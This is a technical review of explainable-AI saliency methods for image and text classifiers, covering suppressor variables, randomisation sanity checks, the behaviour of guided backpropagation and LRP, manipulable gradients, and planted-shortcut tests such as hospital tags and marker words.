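*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a problem with one informative feature and one suppressor. If the noise in the two features is correlated, the gradient, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients (for almost any baseline) all give the suppressor a non-zero score. The methods that give it a score of exactly zero, including the linear pattern, all use the correlations in the training data.

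The formulas also show that pixel flipping rates the suppressor as important, because removing it harms the model, just as removing the noise-cancelling features does in Hooker and colleagues' linear example. Removal tests therefore can't expose this problem, and may give a lower score to a method that leaves the suppressor out.

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, moved on to non-linear tasks. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy backgrounds in 64-by-64-pixel images and tested 16 methods on three kinds of network. Smoothing the background noise makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so background pixels can act as suppressors. In most cases, the smoothing made the maps worse. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task and when both shapes had fixed positions in every image, but they did worse when the shapes could move and rotate.

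A Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the network, beat nearly all the methods in two of the non-linear tasks when backgrounds were smooth. Sharp-edged shapes suit such a filter, so this result is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs. But *Feature salience* (2026) also found, in an experiment with watermarked images, that attributions depended more on how visible a structure was than on what the model had learned about it.

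### A pattern for each neighbourhood

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, proposed a successor called PatternLocal. It approximates the model near one input with a linear function, for instance by using LIME, and then computes a pattern from nearby training data. They illustrate it with two independent signals $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a distractor $d$:

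$$x=(s_1+d,\ s_2-d,\ d),\qquad f(x)=(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)=s_1s_2$$

The class depends only on the sign of $s_1s_2$, and $x_3$ is a suppressor. If $s_1=1$, $s_2=3$ and $d=2$, the input is $(3,1,2)$ and the gradient is $(3,1,-2)$, so the suppressor's derivative is larger in absolute value than that of $x_2$. PatternLocal gives the three features scores in the ratio $3:1:0$.

But their calculation uses covariances from the whole data set. If the neighbourhood is very small, the inputs inside it vary about equally in every direction, and the pattern reduces to the gradient. A smaller neighbourhood therefore makes PatternLocal more precise about one input but less able to reject suppressors.

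On the XAI-TRIS images, Gjølbye and colleagues found that PatternLocal clearly beat the other explanation methods in the non-linear tasks, though edge filters matched or beat it for moving shapes on smooth backgrounds. They tuned every method's settings on images for which they knew the right answer, which made the comparison fair, but users normally don't have such images. They also acknowledge that PatternLocal needs representative training data, preferably with images aligned similarly, as in medical scans.

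### Does the model use the suppressor?

One reply is that the model uses $x_2$, so a faithful map should mark it. In the heartbeat example, if the electrode for $x_2$ came loose and read 0, the output would jump from 0.5 to 2.5. Kindermans and colleagues wrote that LRP and similar methods "do not produce the theoretically correct explanation for a linear model", but this is true only if a correct explanation has to show the signal.

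Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, question what "using a feature" means in examples like this one, where the output is statistically independent of the suppressor. If the heart beats harder, both channels rise together and the output stays the same. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is −1, which describes how the output changes when only $x_2$ changes. An engineer worried about a loose electrode needs to know this, but it would mislead a neuroscientist looking for the source of the brain signal.

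So it matters whether someone is asking which inputs the model uses or what in the data is informative about the target. To see how the methods differ, suppose the data also include $x_3$, an exact copy of $y$ that the model ignores. The input is then $(2.5,2,0.5)$ and the weights are $(1,-1,0)$.

| Method | $x_1$: used and informative | $x_2$: used, not informative | $x_3$: informative, not used |
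|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2.5 | −2 | 0 |
| PatternNet | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient methods correctly identify the inputs the model uses. PatternNet correctly identifies the informative inputs, but it also highlights an input that has no effect on the output. PatternAttribution marks only the input that is both used and informative, so it identifies neither all the used inputs nor all the informative ones.

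The suppressor critique is therefore an objection to using gradients to learn about the world, even when they describe the model faithfully. The earlier objections, that sensitivity isn't contribution, that gradients saturate and that attributions depend on a baseline, concern what the model computes, so they would still apply if every input were informative.

A similar debate about Shapley values contrasts explanations that are "true to the model" with those that are "true to the data". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application, but considers being true to the model best for most uses. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this separates the model from the setting where people use it, making it harder to assess the model's effects on real populations. However, even explanations that are true to the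 data can give suppressors a non-zero score. In the formulas of Wilming and colleagues, SHAP does so whether or not it accounts for correlations in the data.

### What would a correct explanation be?

Haufe and colleagues, who were still revising their paper in April 2026, blame the confusion on how researchers develop explanation methods. Researchers typically design an algorithm first and then look for uses, without defining what a correct answer would be. The paper proposes that developers start by finding out what users need to know, then state it as a formal problem, design a method for it, and check the method with proofs and with data for which the right answer is known. They would work on secondary qualities such as robustness only after that.

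They illustrate the need for this with a hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model might use sex to predict job performance or to remove a sex-related bias from another feature. A regulator would want to know which, but couldn't tell from an attribution alone. A developer who only wants to delete unused inputs doesn't need to know how the model uses sex.

As a first formal criterion, they propose the statistical association property. A method has this property if a non-zero score for a feature always means that the feature is statistically associated with the target:

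$$e_j\neq 0\ \Rightarrow\ x_j\not\perp y$$

Here $e_j$ is the score, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". They call the property necessary but not sufficient for the purposes they discuss, such as checking models and making scientific discoveries. It can't be sufficient, because a method that scores every feature zero also has it.

It also isn't clear that a feature must be associated with the class to be important. In one of the XAI-TRIS tasks, every image contains both shapes, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign (both brighter or both darker than the background). Each shape is bright equally often in both classes, so no single pixel is associated with the class. The criterion would therefore require a correct method to score every pixel zero, although the shapes determine the class completely. Clark and colleagues avoided this by also accepting features that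 are related to the target "by construction", which is possible only when researchers have made the data themselves. Wilming and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that non-linear tasks might need a different definition.

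## Do the maps depend on what the model has learned?

We can reject a saliency map that doesn't depend on the model, even without knowing the correct explanation. A network can no longer classify anything once its trained weights are replaced with random numbers, so a map of its evidence should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and found that some popular methods produce maps that depend surprisingly little on what a network has learned.

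### Random weights and shuffled labels

The weight test compares a trained network's map for an image with the map from a partly randomised copy of the network. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the top layer first and then worked down towards the input, recording a new map at each stage. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others unchanged. They ran these tests on an Inception v3 classifier trained on ImageNet and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

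The label test trains a network on images whose labels have been shuffled, so a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks in the study memorised these labels, matching more than 95% of them on the training images, but did no better than guessing on new images. If such a network gives the same map as one trained on the correct labels, the map can't show how images relate to their labels.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using rank correlations, computed with and without the signs of the attributions. For ImageNet, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of edges. As a check, they compared real maps with random noise, and all the measures were within 0.005 of zero.

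| Method | After randomising weights from the top | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more scattered regions |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

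"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" concludes that the plain gradient and Grad-CAM pass its tests and that guided backpropagation fails them. Grad-CAM's result is less clear than the other two results, because its SSIM scores were about as high as guided backpropagation's.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients are harder to judge because their signed rank correlations fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the outline of a bird remained visible in the maps long after that. The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input value. For a digit on a black background, even a random gradient produces a map in the shape of the digit. Sundararajan and Taly replied that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs (reported in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*). Their reply is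 a fair defence of the numerical results, but it doesn't help someone who looks only at how bright each region is.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. The edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to guided backpropagation's maps. People expect an explanation to highlight object outlines, so an edge map can seem convincing for any prediction.

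Edges can appear in a map without any training, as in a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. Changing a pixel affects at most nine of these ReLUs, and the pixel's derivative depends only on which of them are active. In a uniform area they are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge some are active and others aren't, so the derivative differs and the edge stands out. This affects the plain gradient too, so a gradient map that passes the weight test may still contain features that don't come from training.

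The result for guided backpropagation needs a correction. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed a bug in the original code that kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. Guided backpropagation still failed in their tests, but the failure concerned the later layers. The bug may also have affected a picture in the 2018 paper that shows virtually indistinguishable maps of a hand X-ray from a trained network and a random one.

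Plain gradient maps pass the tests, which shows that they depend on what the network has learned. This is expected, because the gradient is calculated directly from the network's weights. Passing does not answer the objections that gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution, or that they saturate.

### How guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why guided backpropagation gives clean pictures. They began with a network made of one convolutional layer with random filters, a ReLU, and a layer of random weights that produces the class scores.

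Consider one small patch $y$ of the image. On the backward pass, every filter $w$ that responded positively to the patch sends back a copy of itself, multiplied by a weight from the layer above. Guided backpropagation keeps only the copies with positive multipliers. The filters are random, but the ones that responded positively all lean somewhat towards the patch. If the filter weights come from a standard normal distribution, the average contribution before multiplication is

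$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{T}y>0)\big]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a patch of two pixels with values $(0.6,0.8)$, this average is about $(0.24,0.32)$, which has the same proportions as the patch. With enough filters, guided backpropagation therefore redraws each patch, and the patches together make up the image. The class makes no difference, because the positive multipliers have the same average for every class.

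The plain gradient also keeps the copies with negative multipliers. These cancel the positive ones on average, leaving noise. Deconvolution produces noise in this network too, because it doesn't depend on whether a filter responded. But many networks include max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each neighbourhood. That activation usually belongs to a filter that responded, so with max-pooling, deconvolution does depend on which filters responded, and it starts to redraw the image as well.

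Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a photograph of a tabby cat. Guided backpropagation drew a recognisable cat in a network with 256 random filters, but produced noise in a network without local filters, where each of 4,096 hidden units received the whole photograph. Each of these units has to match about 150,000 values at once, so the averaging would need far more of them to work.

Training changes the maps but doesn't make them specific to a class. Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so flat areas and much of the background disappear from the maps. Nie and colleagues call this partial image recovery. When they loaded trained weights into the convolutional layers of VGG-16 and left the fully connected layers random, the maps looked almost the same as those of the fully trained network. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, choosing a different class changed the plain gradient's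 maps much more than those of guided backpropagation or deconvolution.

They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the other two stayed almost the same. They took this as evidence in favour of the gradient map because the label had changed. The evidence is weak, since gradient maps can also change greatly after tiny alterations that don't change the label.

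*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more charitably, arguing that they represent the input information used in the decision rather than a score for each input. On this reading, a user could learn which parts of the image pass through the network's filters. But if the same parts pass through for every class, the map can't explain why the network chose one label over another.

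### Why different classes get the same map

Sixt and colleagues found the same problem in several other methods besides guided backpropagation. These include the LRP rule with $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and with the common setting $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$, as well as PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which did well on suppressor variables.

For the rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the cause is repeated mixing. In a simple example, every layer of the network has two units. The first unit always passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. An explanation of class A starts with all the relevance in the first unit, and an explanation of class B starts with all of it in the second.

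| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five layers, the two explanations are nearly identical. Real layers are larger and differ from one another, but Sixt and colleagues proved a general version. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and under mild conditions a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, $c\gamma^{T}$. Applying it to any starting relevance $v$ gives

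$$c\,\gamma^{T}v=(\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

Here $\gamma^{T}v$ is a single number, so the class can affect only the map's overall brightness, and rescaling the map for display removes that difference.

Negative entries can prevent this convergence. LRP's basic rule has them and doesn't converge, which makes sense because it equals gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method in the study that passed, and Sixt and colleagues attributed this to how it lets positive and negative contributions affect each other. To test this explanation, they built a version that kept the two separate, and it converged as they had predicted. Negative entries aren't always enough, though, since LRP with $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$ has them and still converged in the experiments.

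Sixt and colleagues ran the tests on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In one test, they left the network intact and compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class. Maps from the converging methods had SSIM scores very close to 1, while maps from the other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the LRP maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same.

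LRP users often apply the basic rule to the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule to the convolutional ones. In VGG-16 this made the maps respond to the upper layers, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole areas, while the fine details inside each area stayed the same. In ResNet-50 the combination didn't solve the problem, because most of the network is convolutional and its last layers already mix information from the whole image.

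These failures could go unnoticed for so long partly because most ImageNet photographs feature one kind of object. A map that highlights that object looks right, and few users ask for a map of some other class. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that such a map may be good enough for some purposes. For example, they think that in brain scans of Alzheimer's patients, local features may predict the disease well and there may be little evidence for a competing diagnosis.

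### Objections to the randomisation test

A map that stays the same after randomisation doesn't always mean the method is bad. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so correct maps for the two networks could look alike.

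Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks that require the trained network to ignore part of its input. In one, each image put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always came from one group of five classes, which included espresso, and the other picture was irrelevant. For the trained network, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso, but for a random network it highlighted both pictures. The plain gradient did the same, so they saw no reason on this evidence to prefer one method to the other.

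This result shows that guided backpropagation can reflect training. That is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues if training changed the convolutional layers so that they filter out baboons. But the result doesn't show that the method can explain one class rather than another, because the relevant picture in every image was the one from the first group, and a map could therefore be right without depending on the class.

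Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, object to using the similarity scores to rank methods. They compared the scores with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images, in which they replaced the highest-ranked regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in this test, although guided backpropagation did much worse than those three in the randomisation test.

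One reason for the conflict is that noise does very well under randomisation. SSIM multiplies two fractions, and the second is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of maps $A$ and $B$, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would therefore pass with an almost perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their good result may have nothing to do with the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights can itself make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

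Another reason is that a network with random upper layers still has its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but the activations in one group are ten times as large. If the stronger group makes a positive contribution to a randomised unit, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of contributing more, according to the theorem of Binder and colleagues.

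Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry information around the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated strongly with the old ones. The LRP map also changed little, which was appropriate because the network was still computing much the same function.

These are good reasons not to treat a lower similarity score as a sign of a better explanation. They don't answer the objection to methods that give the same map for every class, because comparing maps between classes doesn't change any weights. Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the randomisation test and recommend using it only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map. Their own standard of comparison, the removal test, also depends heavily on what replaces the removed parts of the input.

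Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, tried to repair the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT) with two new versions. Smooth MPRT averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network once and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. They report that both make the results more reliable. However, a rise in complexity is an indirect sign that the map depends on the model. If randomisation moved a compact bright spot from a dog to a chair, the map would change completely without becoming more complex.

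Researchers still use these tests widely. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists weight randomisation among the measures of fidelity. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applies Efficient MPRT and the random-class test to remote sensing images, and warns that the maps for two labels can look misleadingly similar if a class they share dominates both. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey listed failing the sanity checks as the typical fault of methods that modify backpropagation.

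The result still depends on how the weights are randomised. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that hides random parts of an image. Shuffling the weights cumulatively, from either end of the network, gave correlations between −0.24 and 0.30 with the original map. Shuffling single layers gave correlations of up to 0.92. A high correlation could mean that the explanation ignores that layer or that the layer matters little to the output. Telling which would also require measuring how much the output changed.

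### Gradients that the probabilities don't determine

Plain gradients pass the randomisation test because they depend on the weights, but they can depend on the weights in ways that have no effect on the network's predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed this with a short argument about the softmax. The earlier example added 100 to every class score. Suppose we instead add a function $g(x)$ that varies with the image but is the same for every class. If $f_i$ is the original score of class $i$, then

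$$\frac{e^{f_i(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}=p_i(x)$$

$$\nabla\big(f_i(x)+g(x)\big)=\nabla f_i(x)+\nabla g(x)$$

The probabilities are the same for every image, while each class score's gradient changes by $\nabla g$, which can be almost anything.

For example, a classifier with two classes might have the scores $f_1=2x_1$ and $f_2=0$. The gradient of $f_1$ is $(2,0)$. If we add $5x_2$ to both scores, the gradient becomes $(2,5)$, and $x_2$ now ranks above $x_1$ in a saliency map, even though $x_2$ has no influence on the probabilities. With a photograph, one could choose the added function $g$ so that the map for the predicted class looked like a cat, whatever the photograph showed.

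Heo and colleagues had already retrained networks to give misleading maps, but their networks lost a little accuracy. Here the two networks give the same probabilities for every input, so nobody could tell them apart by testing their predictions. Minimizing the usual training objective doesn't determine $g$ either, because the objective depends only on the probabilities.

Using the gradient of the probability instead removes this freedom. For the logarithm of the probability,

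$$\nabla\log p_i=\nabla f_i-\sum_j p_j\nabla f_j$$

Adding $\nabla g$ to every gradient on the right changes nothing, because the probabilities sum to one, so the extra terms cancel. The gradient of $p_i$ itself is this expression multiplied by $p_i$, so it doesn't change either.

However, the gradient of the probability is close to zero when the network is confident. With two classes and a probability of 0.99 for the predicted one, the formula gives only 1% of the difference between the two classes' gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that random effects of training can then easily dominate the map. They also show that two models can make almost the same predictions but have very different gradients. Adding a fast, shallow wave such as $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to the training loss for a given class, $-\log p_i$, changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10.

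Differentiating the difference between two class scores, $f_i-f_j$, avoids some of these problems. The common function $g$ cancels, and the gradient doesn't shrink merely because the network is confident. The map also explicitly concerns why the network favoured one class over another, such as "cat" over "dog". The shallow wave would still be a problem.

The same argument applies to removal tests that record the class score, because the drop in the score includes any change in $g$. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the probability or the accuracy instead.

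### What might the gradients reflect?

If the gradients of class scores could be almost anything, it is puzzling that they so often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that they describe what images of each class typically look like. The class scores can define a probability density over images:

$$p(x\mid i)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{Z_i}$$

where $Z_i$ is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. Because $Z_i$ doesn't depend on the image, the gradient of $\log p(x\mid i)$ is exactly $\nabla f_i(x)$. On this reading, the input gradient shows how to make an image more typical of its class, and $g$ makes some images more or less common in all classes alike. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that gradients look meaningful when this hidden density resembles the distribution of real images.

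To test the idea, they trained versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a data set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a penalty called score matching, which brings the hidden density closer to the real data, and another a penalty meant to do the opposite. A third version's penalty discouraged large gradients. They then generated images by following each network's gradients towards a class, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

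| Training | Accuracy on photographs | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The last two networks also had the clearest gradient maps, and the network with the worst density had the noisiest. When Srinivas and Fleuret removed the pixels ranked lowest in each map, the clearer maps were better at identifying pixels whose removal had little effect on the network's output.

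They then used the gradients of all four networks to choose pixels to remove from the images given to the ordinary network. The maps from the score-matching and gradient-penalty networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This fits the idea that gradient maps carry information about the data in general. It also suggests that a good removal score doesn't prove that a map describes a particular network's reasoning, since the better maps came from other networks.

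Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using the gradients of class scores to interpret a classifier, but recommend networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty if those gradients must be used. They don't know why ordinary training would make the hidden density resemble real images. Their experiment also doesn't fully separate their explanation from a simpler one, that smoother gradients may account for much of the improvement. Score matching also penalises large gradients, and the gradient penalty alone produced the most recognisable images.

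## Do saliency maps reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing?

A network can do well on a test by using a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right label in the data but has no real connection to the task. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to detect hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray. Many people use saliency maps to catch such shortcuts, with some well-known successes. LRP heatmaps exposed a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites this case, another in which the border of the picture mattered for recognising aeroplanes, and medical studies in which heatmaps helped uncover a reliance on marks or tags in the images.

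We hear about these cases because someone found the shortcut, so we can't use them to estimate how often a map misses a shortcut or highlights a tag that the network doesn't use. To measure that, researchers plant a shortcut themselves, so they know what the network relies on before they look at any maps.

### Bright pixels in an uninformative block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, made each image by stacking two 28-by-28-pixel blocks. One block contained a handwritten 0 or 1, which determined the class. The other, the null block, contained a square pattern that was unrelated to the class. Which block went on top was random.

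The networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blanking out the null block left the predicted label unchanged for almost every image, so a map of the evidence should not highlight that block. The gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient at one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images, and called this feature leakage. To test this, they made a second data set in which the digit was always on top. Ordinary networks trained on these images had gradient maps that highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. The null block looked the same as before, but now no digit ever appeared in its position.

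Their simplified version of the task shows how leakage arises. Each input is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, its sign is the class, and the other nine numbers are 0. A model can classify every input correctly by adding up the first five:

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5$$

If $x_3=1$, the output is 1 and comes entirely from $x_3$. But the derivative is 1 for each of the first five numbers, because any of them would have counted if it hadn't been zero. A linear model can't avoid this. The gradient of a network with a hidden layer could in principle single out $x_3$, but Shah and colleagues proved that for extremely wide networks, one of the solutions sought in training also has equally large gradients in all the places where the signal can appear. In their experiments, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way, while the gradients of adversarially trained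 networks did single out the right number.

This supports the Berlin group's argument more strongly than the example of the rooster behind the flowers, because the researchers knew that the null block was irrelevant to the class. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the leak seems natural in hindsight, because a digit there would have mattered. They worry that a user would think the bright null block was relevant to the prediction.

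Multiplying by the input would remove the leak in the simplified task, where the other numbers are zero. It doesn't help with the images, because the null block has ink in it. Integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, LRP and occlusion all marked the null block in ordinary networks, and in some images LRP marked nothing else. Occlusion doesn't use gradients, so leakage isn't limited to gradient-based methods.

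Shah and colleagues also looked for the problem in real photographs by removing pixels and retraining. They trained new networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, and others on images that kept only those with the smallest. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful whenever they kept less than about 40% of the image. For adversarially trained networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. Ordinary networks passed this test on a data set of house numbers, so the failure isn't universal. The usual objections to retraining also apply.

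### Planted backgrounds and hospital tags

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they showed it the backgrounds alone, it gave the matching label 97% of the time, so it had learned to rely on the background.

They then made maps for 190 images with 15 methods and compared them with an ideal mask that covered the background and left out the animal. The plain gradient's structural similarity to this mask was 0.62, and integrated gradients scored highest at 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored only 0.06 and 0.08, although they had clearly performed best in Hooker and colleagues' retraining tests. These two methods scored 0.89 and 0.98 against a second mask, which weighted the background by the method's own map of the empty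 scene. This second standard is lenient, because a method that only traced the edges of the bamboo would also score well against a mask weighted by its own map.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can identify a misleading background. They also tested wrong labels by flipping 10% of the training labels and comparing the map of each mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps would be little help in finding labelling mistakes.

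The 2022 study added a check for false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of all the children who hadn't reached puberty, and trained a network to estimate bone age from the X-rays. They ran similar experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To test whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of those images to the tag's class. The comparison networks had to switch fewer than 10%.

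The table shows how closely the saliency maps for tagged images matched a mask containing only the tag. An ideal method would score high when the network uses the tag and low when it doesn't.

| Method | Hand, tag used | Hand, tag ignored | Knee, tag used | Knee, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
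| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The differences are small. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. Part of the reason may be that a tag has sharp edges, which can show up in a gradient map even if the network is untrained. The similarity measure also counts areas where the map and the mask are both dark as matches, so the absolute numbers mean little. But this affects both columns, and a user would have to rely on the gap between them. So someone who sees a bright tag on one map can't conclude much from it.

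The researchers also planted a shortcut that is hard to see, a slight blur of the background. None of the methods reliably revealed it, even though the researchers knew where to look.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated the case where the user doesn't know about the shortcut. They took untagged images and compared the maps from a network that relied on the tag with those from a network that didn't. For hand X-rays, guided backpropagation's maps were very similar (0.75), so users would have had no warning. The other methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which counts as weak similarity on the study's scale. Their maps did differ, but not in a way that would lead anyone to suspect a tag. The researchers concluded that the maps are ineffective for finding unknown shortcuts, and advised people to use them only to check a shortcut they already suspect, on images that contain it.

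This test seems harsher than real life. A user who has never thought about hospital tags can still find them by looking through the training X-rays, where every child in one group has a tag. The copyright tag on the horse photographs could show up in a heatmap only because the people examining the classifier looked at photographs that had it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Even so, a trace of the shortcut in an explanation is useful only if a person would notice it and understand what it means.

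### Shortcut words

Bastings and colleagues did a similar experiment with text. They invented marker words that occur in no real review and inserted them into copies of existing examples, which made each data set 20% larger. In the simplest of the three kinds of shortcut they used, a single marker determined the label. In the second, a marker determined the label only if another marker was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two markers came first.

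The networks correctly classified at least 99.7% of the examples with markers. Networks trained without the markers got 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in those texts could have revealed the label. This check is more convincing than those in most planted tests.

The score is the share of the top-ranked words that are markers. It uses the top word for the single-marker shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives the results for short film reviews. BERT is a transformer, and an LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. "Gradient length" is sensitivity analysis that gives each word one score.

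| Method | LSTM, single | LSTM, pair | LSTM, order | BERT, single | BERT, pair | BERT, order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
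| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

For BERT, sensitivity analysis was easily the best method, scoring at least 0.87 on all three data sets. This counts against the view that sensitivity is always the wrong thing to measure. Changing a marker can flip the label, so the network should be sensitive to it. The objection about absent features doesn't apply here, because the methods only rank words that are in the text. The sign of the derivatives doesn't matter for this purpose, and keeping it made the results worse. When Bastings and colleagues averaged each word's signed derivatives, BERT's scores dropped to between 0.34 and 0.46.

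The same method did badly on the LSTM. A score of 0.50 for a pair typically means it found one marker and missed the other. In a data set of toxic comments, a user would have had to read an average of 26 words down the ranking to find both. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they didn't test this.

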